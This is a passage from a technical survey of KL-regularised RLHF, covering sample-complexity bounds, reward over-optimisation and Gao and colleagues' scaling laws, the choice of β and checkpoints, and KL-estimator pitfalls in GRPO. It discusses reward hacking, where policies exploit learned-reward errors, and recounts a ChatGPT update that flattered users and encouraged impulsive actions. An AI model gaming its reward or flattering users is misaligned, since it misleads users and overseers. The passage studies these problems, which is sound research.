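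The theorem also assumes that people choose as the Bradley–Terry model describes and that the true reward is among the functions the developer can fit. The factor for the range of the rewards grows exponentially with that range, and is about 55 in the example, where the learned rewards have a range of 4.

Even when all the assumptions hold, the faster rate applies to the regret, not to the true reward. Suppose the reward model scores A and C correctly but scores B at 0.9 instead of 1. At β = 1, the regret is 0.001, but the mean true reward is 0.023 lower under π̂ than under π*. If the reward model scored B at 1.1 instead, the regret would be about the same, but the mean true reward would be 0.023 higher than under π*. The regret is small in both cases because π* balances the true reward against the penalty, so near π* the change in the penalty almost cancels the change in the true reward.

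Halving such an error cuts the regret to a quarter but only halves the difference in true reward. For a developer who treats the penalty as a safety margin and cares about the true reward, the data requirement therefore returns to 1/ε². Zhao et al. (2025) note that no method can need less data than this when performance is measured by reward without a penalty.

The advantage also fades as the penalty weakens. *On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization* (Ji, Di and colleagues, 2026) shows where the fast rate ends when the learner sees noisy rewards instead of comparisons. Let M be the number of prompts times the number of responses to each, times the largest ratio of π* to the reference policy. With n observations, and ignoring constants and logarithms, a pessimistic method has regret M/(βn) when β is above √(M/n), and √(M/n) when β is below that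 threshold. No method can do substantially better in the worst case.

With M = 1,000 and n = 100,000, the change occurs at β = 0.1. At β = 1, the regret is about 0.01, and ten times as much data would reduce it to 0.001. At β = 0.01, the regret is about 0.1, and ten times as much data would reduce it only to about 0.03.

Those figures are for a method that allows for uncertainty. Ji and colleagues note that Wu and colleagues' guarantee for the plain learned-reward tilt contains a factor exponential in 1/β. *Fast Rates for Offline Q-Learning with KL Regularization* (2026) finds a similar factor for tasks that take several steps. The bound for its first algorithm grows exponentially with both 1/β and the square of the number of steps, while its second algorithm avoids the exponential and keeps the fast rate. So a weak penalty doesn't have to bring an exponential factor, but the known guarantees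 for using π̂ unchanged are poor at small β, which a developer who mainly wants true reward would prefer.

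## Over-optimisation in experiments

In the example with responses A, B and C, lowering β first raised the true reward slightly and then reduced it to far below its starting value. Since 2020, researchers have looked for the same rise and fall in real language models.

### What counts as over-optimisation

Over-optimisation occurs when further increases in the learned reward lower the true reward. To detect it, a researcher needs to know both rewards for policies optimised to different degrees. Suppose three successive checkpoints of a training run have mean learned rewards of 1, 2 and 3. If their mean true rewards are 0.5, 0.8 and 0.6, the run over-optimised after the second checkpoint. If their mean true rewards are 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5, it didn't, even though the learned reward overstates the true reward by a growing margin.

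Random error alone can produce such a growing shortfall. In the earlier example with normally distributed rewards and independent errors, most of the apparent gain was error, yet a stronger tilt always raised the true reward. Gao and colleagues call this effect regressional Goodhart, after Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Because they saw the true reward fall, they concluded that random error was not the only cause, and mainly blamed responses unlike the reward model's training data. For example, a reward model that scores longer responses higher may keep doing so after extra length has stopped helping.

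Overfitting is a fault of the reward model alone. The model fits its training comparisons better than new ones, and a held-out set of comparisons reveals this. Over-optimisation can happen without overfitting if neither the training set nor the held-out set contains the kind of response that the policy will learn to produce. Testing the finished policy on new prompts reveals over-optimisation only if someone measures the true reward, because a policy that has learned to write overrated answers gets high learned rewards on those prompts too.

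### Human judges in 2020

Stiennon and colleagues used PPO to train summarisation policies at a range of β values against an early version of their reward model. Labellers compared each policy's summaries with human-written ones. Light optimisation improved the summaries. With weaker penalties, labellers preferred the policies' summaries less often than the reward model predicted, and eventually the reward model's scores correlated negatively with the labellers' choices. At least one policy was about 250 nats from the reference, roughly thirty times the divergence that Ziegler and colleagues had aimed for.

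This is still some of the most direct evidence on RLHF, because people judged the policies and each value of β corresponds to a different π̂. But it covers one reward model and one task, and human labels cost too much to trace the curve in detail.

The same researchers also optimised rewards with a simpler method, best-of-n sampling, with n up to 2,048. They compared their reward models with ROUGE, the standard automatic score, which is based on word overlap with a reference summary. Although learned rewards can also be over-optimised, selecting by ROUGE stopped helping after much less optimisation and at a much lower rate of human preference.

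### How far best-of-n moves the policy

Best-of-n, which keeps the highest-scoring of n responses, takes little compute to study because one large pool of scored responses gives the result for every smaller n.

Its KL divergence from the reference policy has a simple formula. Rank all possible responses to a prompt by learned reward, and let u be a response's quantile, from 0 at the bottom to 1 at the top. A single draw is equally likely to fall anywhere in that range. The best of n draws falls below u only if all n do, which has probability uⁿ, so the density of its quantile is n u^(n−1). The divergence between these two distributions is

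KL = ∫ n u^(n−1) log(n u^(n−1)) du = log n − (n − 1)/n.

| n | KL (nats) | Chance that the chosen response is in the top 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.19 | 2% |
| 16 | 1.84 | 15% |
| 64 | 3.17 | 47% |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | over 99.9% |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | over 99.9% |

For large n, each additional nat of divergence takes about 2.7 times as many samples. The formula assumes that no two draws tie. With ties or repeated responses, the true divergence is smaller than the formula gives. In the example with responses A, B and C, selecting by the true reward moves the policy at most 0.94 nats, however large n is, because that is the divergence of always answering B.

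Unlike the tilted policy, best-of-n depends only on how the reward model ranks responses, not on the scale of its scores.

### Gao and colleagues' scaling laws

Gao and colleagues used a 6-billion-parameter gold model in place of people, so they could score policies at every stage of optimisation. They plotted the gold reward against d, the square root of the KL divergence. The square root is a natural scale because a small tilt raises the mean of the reward used for the tilt by about Var/β and produces a KL divergence of about Var/(2β²) nats, where Var is the variance of that reward under the reference policy. The gain is therefore proportional to √KL. For normally distributed rewards, this proportionality holds at every β.

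They set the gold reward of the starting policy to zero and found that these two formulas fitted the gains:

best-of-n: d(a − b d)

RL with PPO: d(a − b log d)

The coefficients a and b are α and β in the paper, renamed here because β already means the KL coefficient. The coefficient a describes the early gain, and b describes the damage that builds up. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = a/(2b), with a gain of a²/(4b), and returns to zero at four times the KL of the peak. With a = 1 and b = 0.2, the peak is at 6.25 nats, or about 1,400 samples, and the gain is back to zero by 25 nats. The RL curve peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1) and returns to zero at about 7.4 times the KL of its peak. The RL formula can't be right very close to the reference policy, where its slope is infinite.

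Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, about 6 nats, and then tested it up to n = 60,000, about 10 nats. It predicted the new results well, which is stronger evidence for the formula than a good fit to the data used to choose it.

Larger proxy reward models did better. Across the proxies trained on 90,000 comparisons, both best-of-n coefficients changed smoothly with size, roughly logarithmically. For RL, the same value of a fit all sizes, while b fell as the proxy grew. In the best-of-n formula, halving b with a fixed doubles the maximum gain and quadruples the KL at which it occurs.

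More data also helped, but less regularly, and Gao and colleagues found no simple rule for how a and b depend on the amount of data. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than guessing, which gives a loss of 0.693. Repeated passes over the same comparisons didn't solve this. One pass through 2,000 comparisons gave a held-out loss of 0.686, four passes gave 0.684, and one pass through 8,000 different comparisons gave 0.655.

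Policy size mattered less than expected. A 6-billion-parameter policy started with a higher gold reward than a 1.2-billion-parameter one and gained less from optimisation, but gold reward peaked at almost the same divergence for both.

Gao and colleagues found that PPO needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n to reach the same gold reward, and that its gold reward also began to fall at a higher divergence. When they plotted gold reward against learned reward, the two methods looked much more alike, though PPO reached a higher peak. So a KL value that is safe for one method can't serve as a limit for another.

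In these RL runs, Gao and colleagues set the KL coefficient to zero. The policy that maximised their objective was therefore the limit of π̂ as β approaches zero, which gives only top-scoring responses. The curve shows the path PPO took towards that limit. The next section covers their runs with a penalty. The best-of-n results are closer to a series of learned-reward tilts with falling β.

### How much optimisation the data can support

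In September 2026, Aouad and colleagues proposed a law for the amount of data. In their theoretical model, every response has a true reward drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Each response is a possible answer to a given prompt with probability p. The developer has M comparisons, between pairs she chose without knowing their rewards, and a budget of K nats. They prove that no policy can raise the mean true reward by more than

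σ √(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

By the same square-root law, a policy with a KL divergence of K nats from one that ignores rewards can raise the mean of a normally distributed reward by at most σ√(2K), where σ is the reward's standard deviation.

The limit from M arises because M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, about 2pM of which suit the prompt, and give no information about any others. The policy can do no better than pick the best of those 2pM, and the largest of m draws from a normal distribution is on average at most σ√(2 log m) above the mean.

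With σ = 1 and p = 1, a thousand comparisons limit the gain to 3.9, a hundred thousand to 4.9 and ten million to 5.8, so ten thousand times as much data raises the limit by about half. Aouad and colleagues also show that, when M and K are large, a developer can come within a factor of about √2 of the limit by comparing every pair in a set of about √(2M) responses. The result has the same form with noisy Bradley–Terry labels.

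They advise letting the KL budget grow with log(pM), so ten times as many comparisons would justify about 2.3 more nats. A smaller budget wastes information, and a larger one risks over-optimisation.

The theorem proves that gains stop growing past that budget, but it doesn't prove that the true reward then falls. The learned reward used in the proof can't be over-optimised on average, because it is the average of the possible true rewards, weighted by their plausibility. In the earlier discussion of estimation, π̂ would have been the right choice if r̂ had been this average. With this learned reward, a policy's expected true reward equals its expected learned reward, so a larger budget can't lower either. A fall in the true reward is therefore a sign that the fitted r̂ isn't this average.

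To test the law, Aouad and colleagues used the 70-billion-parameter gold model and smaller proxies described earlier. For each of 1,000 prompts, they drew 600 responses from a 4-billion-parameter model and split them into 300 pairs. They varied M from 600 to 300,000 by changing the number of prompts used. They then optimised against each proxy on 128 new prompts and recorded the highest gold reward reached at any strength of optimisation.

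In each setting, they had ten points, one for each value of M, and fitted a straight line to them against each of four functions of M. The table gives the share of the variation that each line explains (R²) in some of the settings.

| Proxy | Labels | Method | √log M | log M | √M | M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | Exact | Best-of-n | 0.992 | 0.990 | 0.803 | 0.571 |
| 0.6B | Exact | Tilting | 0.991 | 0.988 | 0.795 | 0.564 |
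| 0.6B | Noisy | Tilting | 0.947 | 0.949 | 0.767 | 0.527 |
| 1.7B | Noisy | Tilting | 0.953 | 0.948 | 0.734 | 0.502 |
| 4B | Exact | Tilting | 0.970 | 0.963 | 0.721 | 0.476 |

With exact labels, the predicted form explains 97% to 99% of the variation for every proxy and both methods. With noisy labels, a third of which differ from the exact ones, it explains about 95% to 96%.

The fits clearly rule out growth in proportion to M or √M, but they distinguish less clearly between log M and √log M. The two fit equally well for the 0.6-billion-parameter proxy, though √log M fits significantly better for the larger proxies with exact labels. To repeat the gain from increasing the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000, a developer would need about 150 million comparisons if the gain follows log M, and about 1.2 billion if it follows √log M.

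Aouad and colleagues approximated the tilted policy π̂ by reweighting samples, without a training run, so neither PPO's noise nor the limits of a policy network can explain why the gains level off. A developer who could sample perfectly from π̂ would reach the same limit.

Two features of the experiment limit what a developer can conclude from it. Aouad and colleagues chose the best β for each proxy using the gold reward, which a developer can't see. And reweighting 8,192 samples can't move a policy by more than log 8,192, or about 9 nats, in KL, so the experiment doesn't cover penalties so weak that π̂ lies further away. In addition, the fits describe the height of the peak, so they support the advice about the KL budget only indirectly.

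### One peak or several

If the true reward rises to a single peak and then falls, a developer can strengthen optimisation step by step and stop when the reward first declines. Khalaf and colleagues offer a theorem to support this, which states that under best-of-n and similar methods, any bounded true reward either keeps moving in one direction or changes direction exactly once. The turn can be a peak, which they call reward hacking, or a trough, which they call reward grokking.

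The theorem is too general. Suppose the true reward is 1 for responses whose learned reward lies between the 60th and 70th percentiles or between the 99th and 99.5th, and 0 for all others. Under best-of-n the mean true reward is then

0.7ⁿ − 0.6ⁿ + 0.995ⁿ − 0.99ⁿ.

It rises to 0.14 at n = 3, falls to 0.07 at n = 12, climbs to 0.25 near n = 139 and then falls towards zero. A developer who stopped at the first decline would miss most of the possible gain. The proof wrongly applies a rule about a fixed function to one that changes with n.

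*Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) gives a sufficient condition for the mean true reward under best-of-n to have at most one peak as n increases. Let Q(u) be the mean true reward of responses at quantile u of the learned reward. The mean true reward under best-of-n is the average of Q(u) with weights n u^(n−1), and the paper proves that, as n increases, this average changes direction no more often than Q does. It therefore has at most one peak if Q rises and then falls.

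The exponential weights of the tilted policy have the property this result depends on, so a similar result holds for π̂. If the mean true reward rises and then falls as the learned reward increases, the true reward of π̂ has at most one peak as β decreases. The example with the overrated response C meets this condition and has its single peak near β = 3.5.

A developer can't check the condition fully from a limited sample. Gui and colleagues show that if two reward models differ only in their top 0.1% of responses, the mean true reward can differ by at most 1% of its range at n = 10, but by up to 63% at n = 1,000. If the curve is still rising at the largest n tested, a developer can't infer from this whether it will keep rising at larger n.

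In Khalaf and colleagues' experiments with a gold model, some proxies produced the rise and fall mentioned earlier, while with others selection did harm from the start. The rise and fall appeared under Best-of-Poisson as well as best-of-n. Best-of-Poisson closely approximates a tilted policy, so this is further evidence that π̂ itself can over-optimise.

To find out how common over-optimisation is, Gui and colleagues used public data in which each response is either correct or incorrect, so they needed no gold model. The data covers 13 reward models on five tasks, with 32 responses to each prompt. In 59 of the 65 combinations of model and task, the top eighth of responses by learned reward were correct at least as often as the average response. The six exceptions were all in one programming test. In one of these, accuracy peaked at n = 2 and was 6 percentage points lower at n = 32. In three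 others, any selection lowered accuracy, by up to 17 points.

This failure rate is lower than one might expect from the gold-model curves, but selection was also fairly weak, since best-of-32 moves a policy by only 2.5 nats. Ordinary accuracy at ranking the same responses predicted the failures almost as well as Gui and colleagues' measure of the top scores did.

### When a more accurate judge trains a worse policy

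Ranking accuracy is less reliable as a guide once the policy itself changes. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, studied language models that judge pairs of stories, either answering at once or reasoning in writing first. A 32-billion-parameter judge trained on Reddit votes served as the gold model and labelled the comparisons used to train smaller judges of both kinds. A policy then learned through online DPO from the smaller judges' choices between pairs of stories it wrote during training.

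On a fixed set of stories, reasoning judges of every size agreed with the gold model more often than judges that answered immediately. But in seven of eight matched settings, the policy trained with the immediate judge reached a higher peak Elo rating under the gold model. The average gap was 126 points, which corresponds to winning about two comparisons in three.

The same happened with two versions of one judge, a reasoning model with 4 billion parameters. It was 79.2% accurate partway through its training and 82.3% accurate at the end, but the earlier version trained the better policy. The final ratings also show over-optimisation, since policies trained by reasoning judges lost an average of 130 Elo points between their peak and the end of the run, compared with 60 for the others.

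With a reasoning judge of fixed size, larger policies peaked sooner. The 8-billion-parameter policy peaked around step 130 and the 4-billion-parameter one around step 320, while the two smallest were still near their best at the end of training. This differs from Gao and colleagues' result for policy size, though they measured the peak in KL rather than training steps and used a different algorithm. If the pattern holds more widely, a reward model that was safe for one policy may not be safe for a larger one trained for the same number of steps.

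Raychev and colleagues can't say whether reasoning caused the difference, because they also trained the two kinds of judge by different methods. But their results show that the most accurate r̂ on a fixed test isn't always the best one to optimise.

### What gold models leave out

A check with another judge makes the difference between the two kinds less certain. Raychev and colleagues took the best policies from two of the settings and asked a different language model, with 235 billion parameters, to compare their stories. It chose the story from the policy favoured by the gold model in only 42 of 80 cases (52.5%). The true rate could be from 42% to 63%, so the advantage might be small or absent. The gold model was a judge that answered at once, from the same family as the smaller judges, and may have shared some of their preferences. In one setting, 94% of the stories from a highly rated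 policy began with the same line.

An example in Gao and colleagues' appendix shows a similar problem on a small scale. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", best-of-10 returned "A sponge", with a gold score of 0.48. Best-of-1,000 returned an answer about a tornado, with a higher learned reward but a gold score of −0.34. Best-of-30,000 returned one about a pothole, which the gold model scored at 0.55, higher than the sponge.

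Gold-model experiments are a good way to study how errors in a learned reward affect a policy. Researchers know the function that produced the labels, so they can change the amount of data, the noise or the size of the proxy and measure the effect directly. They have repeatedly found that the true reward can fall while the learned reward rises, and that better reward models delay or reduce the fall. Stiennon and colleagues saw the same fall with human judges, so it isn't an artefact of using one network to score another.

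The numbers are much less likely to carry over to people. A peak at 6 nats, or a certain gain from doubling the data, depends on how the particular proxy and gold model differ. The experiment understates over-optimisation when the two models share a weakness. It may overstate the problem if the gold model is unreliable on unusual text, because its score could then drop for responses that people would like.

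Gao and colleagues acknowledge a larger omission, the mismatch between people's labels and what those people want. No gold-model experiment can detect this mismatch, because the gold model's scores are correct by definition.

### Sycophancy in ChatGPT

A mismatch between people's ratings and what they want seems to have affected ChatGPT. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later and explained what had happened in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

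According to that account, OpenAI trains its models with RL on several reward signals at once. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of responses. OpenAI believed that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also noted that user ratings can favour agreeable answers.

The update did well in offline evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy among its release checks and decided to go ahead, which it later called the wrong decision.

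The case shows that a developer can raise a reward based on real people's ratings, get a model that those people like in a trial, and still withdraw it within days. If r* describes users' immediate ratings, the update may well have been an improvement, but OpenAI judged it by a different standard. The case doesn't measure over-optimisation in the strict sense, because OpenAI published no curve of true reward against learned reward and had changed the reward rather than simply optimising the old one harder. OpenAI also named other changes, including to memory, that may have contributed.

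## The KL penalty, early stopping and what training reaches

A developer who expects the true reward to peak and then fall can raise the KL coefficient β or stop the run early. Both keep the trained policy away from the one that scores highest on r̂. Whether she loses anything as a result depends on why she uses a KL penalty.

### What β stands for

The KL penalty may express a developer's real preference for staying near the reference policy. β is then the amount of reward she would give up to avoid one nat of divergence, and she would keep the same β if she had the true reward. Ziegler and colleagues' story experiments fit this description, because they relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent. Such a developer wants π*, and π̂ is a good substitute to the extent that r̂ is accurate.

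β can also set the strength of a prior. Vojnovic and Yun (2025), in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, describe the tilted policy as a logarithmic pool, which merges two probability distributions by raising each to a power and multiplying them. One is the reference policy, with weight 1. The other gives each response a probability proportional to exp(r), with weight 1/β. At β = 1 the two count equally, and at β = 0.04 the reward counts 25 times as much. On this reading, a developer wants π̂ if 1/β matches how far she trusts the reward model relative to the reference policy, and she should lower β when the reward model improves.

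Textbooks tend to present β as a safety margin. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) introduces the penalty because a policy that maximises the learned reward alone may exploit its errors. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) advises letting the policy move far enough to improve behaviour, but not so far that training optimises the proxy "outside its reliable domain". A developer who thinks this way wants the policy with the highest true reward, and π̂ at any given β is only a candidate for that policy.

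*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) argues for correcting the reward instead of relying on a KL penalty, which doesn't address the real problem because training still maximises the same wrong reward over a smaller set of policies. The criticism is fair, but a smaller set can still help a lot. In the example with the overrated response C, raising β from 1 to 4 lifted the mean true reward of π̂ from −0.01 to 0.396.

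A developer can have more than one of these motives. Suppose that in the same example she values closeness to the reference policy at one unit of reward per nat. Training with β = 1 gives a policy worth −0.69 to her (its true reward minus its divergence), while the reference policy is worth 0.37. She does best by training with β near 6, which gives 0.385. Her preference accounts for only 1 of that β, and the rest is due to the faulty reward. The β a developer uses is therefore not enough to infer what she wants.

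### Gao and colleagues' runs with a penalty

Gao and colleagues used no KL penalty in most of their RL runs, but in one experiment they trained a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against a proxy of the same size with a range of KL coefficients. The curves of gold reward against divergence from the starting policy overlapped for the different coefficients. A larger penalty only made the gold reward level off earlier, at a smaller divergence. A developer could have reached any point on the curve by training without a penalty and stopping at the right time.

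The tilting formula gives a reason to expect this. PPO limits how far each update moves from the most recent policy. In an idealised version, each step maximises r̂ minus c times the divergence from the previous policy, so it multiplies every probability by exp(r̂/c) and renormalises. After k steps the policy is

π_k(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) exp(k r̂(x, y) / c),

which is the learned-reward tilt with β = c/k. With c = 10, the run passes through the tilt for β = 10 after one step, β = 1 after ten and β = 0.1 after a hundred. Early stopping and a penalty would then give exactly the same policies.

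In the real runs, policies trained with a KL penalty had higher learned rewards than those trained without one at the same divergence, so the policies were different even though their gold rewards were about the same. By the identity from the proof of optimality, if two policies are equally far from the reference and one has a learned reward higher by g, that one is closer to π̂ by g/β nats, for any β. If g is 0.2, it is closer by 0.2 nats at β = 1 and by 2 nats at β = 0.1. The penalty therefore brought policies closer to every learned-reward tilt, with no measurable gain in gold reward.

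This is the most direct evidence so far that getting closer to π̂ may bring no benefit, but it comes from one policy size and one proxy size. Gao and colleagues warn that the result could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters, and they don't know why PPO's limit on each update seems to cause less over-optimisation than an explicit penalty. Perhaps a run with a penalty takes many more steps to reach a given divergence, and the policy exploits the proxy during the extra steps. The equivalence must also fail for a good enough reward model. If r̂ matched the gold reward exactly, any extra learned reward would be extra gold reward, and the run with a penalty would do better.

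*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) compares two procedures that have the same optimum. One trains in stages with a fixed KL coefficient β and makes the current policy the new reference at the start of each stage. If every stage converges, the policy after i stages is the original reference tilted with β/i. The other keeps the original reference and lowers the coefficient to β/i in stage i, which gives the same optimum. Resetting the reference gave better results, so at least one procedure didn't reach the optimum. The paper suggests that the reset keeps the policy near the good responses that the previous stage found.

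In that paper's experiment with a 1-billion-parameter summarisation model, allowing more steps between resets improved the gold reward at a given divergence. So optimising further towards a nearby tilt can help, even if a long run towards a distant one does harm.

### Choosing β and the checkpoint

The RLHF objective can't be used to choose β, because the best possible penalised score, β log Z, never falls as β is reduced. A developer who chose β by this score would always pick the smallest value available. With the faulty reward in the three-response example, the score is 0.48 at β = 4, 0.79 at β = 1 and 1.75 at β = 0.5, although the mean true reward falls steeply over that range.

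Her β has to come from somewhere else, such as a library's default or a test in which people compare the finished policies. If she uses such a test to choose β or the checkpoint, the policy she deploys depends on evidence that r̂ doesn't contain. Two developers with the same reward model, reference policy and code could deploy different policies because their evaluators disagreed.

A defender of π̂ can reply that this is ordinary model selection. A statistician who uses held-out data to choose the size of a regression penalty is still doing regression. Likewise, the learned-reward tilts form a family with one adjustable number, β. The comparisons determine r̂, the held-out judgements determine β, and the result is still π̂ for some β.

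This describes the practice well for the choice of β and for runs that converge. But it makes π̂ one of several candidates, and the evaluators choose among them. The analogy with regression is also imperfect. Held-out data in regression measures the same kind of error that the fit was reducing, whereas evaluators who read a policy's own responses can find faults that r̂ rewards at every useful β, such as invented sources. A developer who learned of these faults would collect new comparisons rather than settle for the least bad β.

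The reply works less well for checkpoints, because the policy partway through a run may not match any tilt. Mittal, Gagnon and Lajoie (2026), in *Beyond Distribution Sharpening*, show how much the choice of checkpoint can matter when the reward is poor. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct without a KL penalty on two rewards: whether the answer to a mathematics problem was correct, and the original model's log-probability for the response. They tested an early-stopped checkpoint and the last one on 500 problems.

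| Reward | Accuracy, early-stopped | Accuracy, last checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 66.8% | 66.9% |
| Log-probability of the response | 63.5% | 19.6% |

The model's most probable responses tend to be short, so a long run with log-probability as the reward drifted towards short responses. Neither reward came from human comparisons, but the safety-margin view would predict the difference between them. Training to the end did no harm with the reward that measured what the researchers wanted, while the other reward needed early stopping to produce a good model.

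Selecting among checkpoints adds little sampling error. Tang and colleagues prove a bound in which choosing among M checkpoints adds log M to a term for sampling error. At 95% confidence, choosing among 20 checkpoints takes about 60% more test prompts than evaluating one with the same guarantee, provided the developer fixes the 20 before she sees the test results. The theorem assumes that she scores checkpoints with the learned reward r̂, so errors in r̂ remain however many prompts she uses. Human scores would avoid those errors, but people would have to read the responses.

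### Why training can stop far from π̂

Even a developer who tries to reach the optimum may be unable to get close to it. The proof that there is a single optimum treats the response probabilities as free to vary, but training adjusts a network's parameters, and the objective isn't concave in those parameters, even if every response has its own.

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows that training can be extremely slow even when the reward model ranks every pair correctly. The policy learns from differences in reward among the responses it produces. If the reward model gives nearly the same score to all the probable responses, the gradient almost vanishes. The paper proves that the time needed to raise the mean reward by a fixed amount grows at least as fast as V^(−1/3), where V is the variance of the learned reward under the starting policy.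 Cutting V to a thousandth of its value therefore raises this lower bound tenfold.

Suppose the reference policy produces an excellent response once in a million samples, with a reward of 1, and every other response has a reward of 0. At β = 0.05, π̂ produces the excellent response 99.8% of the time. But the variance of the reward under the reference policy is only about 10⁻⁶, and if a training run draws a few hundred thousand responses to this prompt, they probably won't include the excellent one.

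A better reward model can therefore have a better π̂ and still produce a worse π_θ in the time available. Razin and colleagues prove an extreme case in which a perfectly accurate reward model raises the true reward arbitrarily slowly, while one that ranks almost every pair wrongly raises it quickly. The proof assumes exact gradients and a separate parameter for each response. In experiments with models of up to 8 billion parameters, they found that training on a proxy could beat training on the true reward if the proxy's rewards for different responses were further apart. A reward model that works well for one policy can also give nearly equal rewards to another policy's responses, because the two policies produce different responses. The tilting formula doesn't describe how fast training changes the policy, so it can't predict these effects.

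One policy may be better than another even when both optimise the objective equally well. In *KL-Regularised Q-Learning*, Brown, Wells and colleagues (2025) argue that PPO handles the KL constraint in an ad hoc way, and they derive an alternative from the KL-penalised problem. On summarisation and dialogue, their method optimised the objective about as well as PPO, but language-model judges consistently preferred its responses to PPO's.

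### When the code contains a different penalty

Training programs can't sum the divergence over all possible responses, so they estimate it from samples. The plain estimate for a sampled response is log ρ, where ρ = π_θ(y|x)/π_ref(y|x). Many programs instead use log ρ + 1/ρ − 1, which has the same average and usually varies less from sample to sample.

Training uses the gradient of the divergence, though, and an estimate with the right average can have the wrong gradient. Changing the policy changes both the value of log ρ for each response and how often each response is sampled. Differentiating the estimate directly captures only the first change. For log ρ, that leaves the average gradient of log π_θ, which is zero because the probabilities sum to one. A developer who adds β log ρ to the loss this way therefore adds noise to the gradient but no penalty, whatever the value of β.

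PPO, as usually used in RLHF, avoids the mistake by subtracting β log ρ from each response's reward. *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF* (Liu, Liu et al., 2025) proves that this gives the correct gradient when the responses come from the current policy, and that adding half the square of log ρ to the loss does too.

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a popular successor to PPO, instead adds the lower-variance estimate to the loss. Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, show that its average gradient belongs to the reversed divergence, KL(π_ref ‖ π). The policy that maximises the reward minus β times that divergence is

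π(y|x) = β π_ref(y|x) / (λ − r(x, y)),

with λ chosen so that the probabilities sum to one. In the three-response example at β = 1, the two penalties lead to these policies.

| Reward | Penalty | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | Standard (tilted policy) | 0.361 | 0.638 | 0.001 |
| True | Reversed | 0.370 | 0.627 | 0.003 |
| Learned, C overrated | Standard (tilted policy) | 0.272 | 0.481 | 0.247 |
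| Learned, C overrated | Reversed | 0.149 | 0.129 | 0.721 |

With the true reward, the difference hardly matters. With the faulty reward, the bad response rises from a quarter of the output to nearly three-quarters. Liu and colleagues explain why the reversed penalty is weak in such cases. If training has made a response a thousand times as probable as it was, the correct gradient pulls it back with a weight of log 1,000, or 6.9. In GRPO the weight is 1 − 1/ρ, where ρ is that thousandfold ratio, so it never exceeds 1. The penalty therefore falls furthest short of the correct one on responses that have become much more common, as overrated responses do.

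Tang and Munos confirmed the difference in a problem small enough to compute both optimal policies. With the correct gradient, the policy approached the tilted policy, and more samples per update brought it closer. With GRPO's gradient, the policy converged on the other optimum, and its distance from the tilted policy levelled off. For real language models, even that optimum is only a guide to what training reaches, because training code usually adds up a separate penalty for each token and leaves out how early tokens affect later ones.

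GRPO also alters the reward. It draws a group of responses to each prompt, subtracts the group's mean reward and divides by its standard deviation. Suppose two responses are equally common under the reference policy and their learned rewards differ by 0.001. With β at 0.04, which Vojnovic and Yun give as the default in Hugging Face's TRL training library, the learned-reward tilt gives the higher-scoring response a probability of 50.6%. By their analysis, GRPO with very large groups settles on a policy that gives it 99.96%, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the size of the gap. An error of 0.001 in the reward model could therefore determine which of the two responses the policy gives almost every time.

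*A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) tested these choices on large models by training Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics problems. Putting log ρ in the loss made several runs unstable. Putting the lower-variance estimate in the reward caused partial or complete collapse at every β tested. GRPO's arrangement was stable, but the correct gradient gave better results. At β = 0.05, its average relative advantage over GRPO's arrangement for Qwen was 6% on mathematics and 19% on college science questions outside the training material. For Llama, it was 16% on mathematics and 4% on science. So correcting the gradient, which makes the tilted policy the true optimum of training, helped here. But the reward was a check of the final answer, so there was little reward error for a better optimiser to exploit.

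They also found that the penalty can stabilise training, a use that has little to do with what the training is meant to achieve. Large training runs often use responses generated by a slightly older version of the policy. With that delay, training on an arithmetic game became unstable without a KL term, and a coefficient of 0.005 was enough to stabilise it. Delayed responses also bias the gradient unless they are reweighted, and *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies which weights restore the exact gradient.

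Clipping also changes the objective. Some programs cap log ρ at a threshold, τ, because a few responses with extreme values can dominate a batch. Tang and colleagues show that the resulting objective can differ from the intended one by up to β times the average amount cut off, and that using more prompts or samples doesn't remove this mismatch. With τ = 5, the penalty is the same whether a policy makes a response 150 times or a million times as common.

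The optimum can move far as a result. In the three-response example with C overrated, β = 1 and τ = 2, always answering C scores 4 − 2 = 2, while π̂ scores 1.09. Tang and colleagues recommend setting τ so that the share of responses it clips shrinks as the sample grows. With four responses per prompt and 95% confidence, their rule clips about 14% of responses for 1,000 prompts and 1.4% for 100,000. They derived the rule by minimising an upper bound and didn't test it on language models.

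### Coefficients in recent recipes

Published training recipes from 2025 and 2026 mostly use very small coefficients or none.

According to *DAPO* (2025), which presents an open system for training reasoning models, RLHF aims to align a model's behaviour without moving it far from its starting point. A model that learns long reasoning moves far anyway, so the paper considers the restriction unnecessary. *DAPO* also replaces the reward model with a check of the final answer, to avoid reward hacking. *Euston* (2026), which trains a model to judge mathematical statements true or false, keeps a KL coefficient of 0.001. The paper says this gives the policy substantial freedom, so it treats its test of general ability as essential. *Aryabhata 2* (2026) drops the penalty because the policy and the reference model didn't both fit in the memory of two H100 processors.

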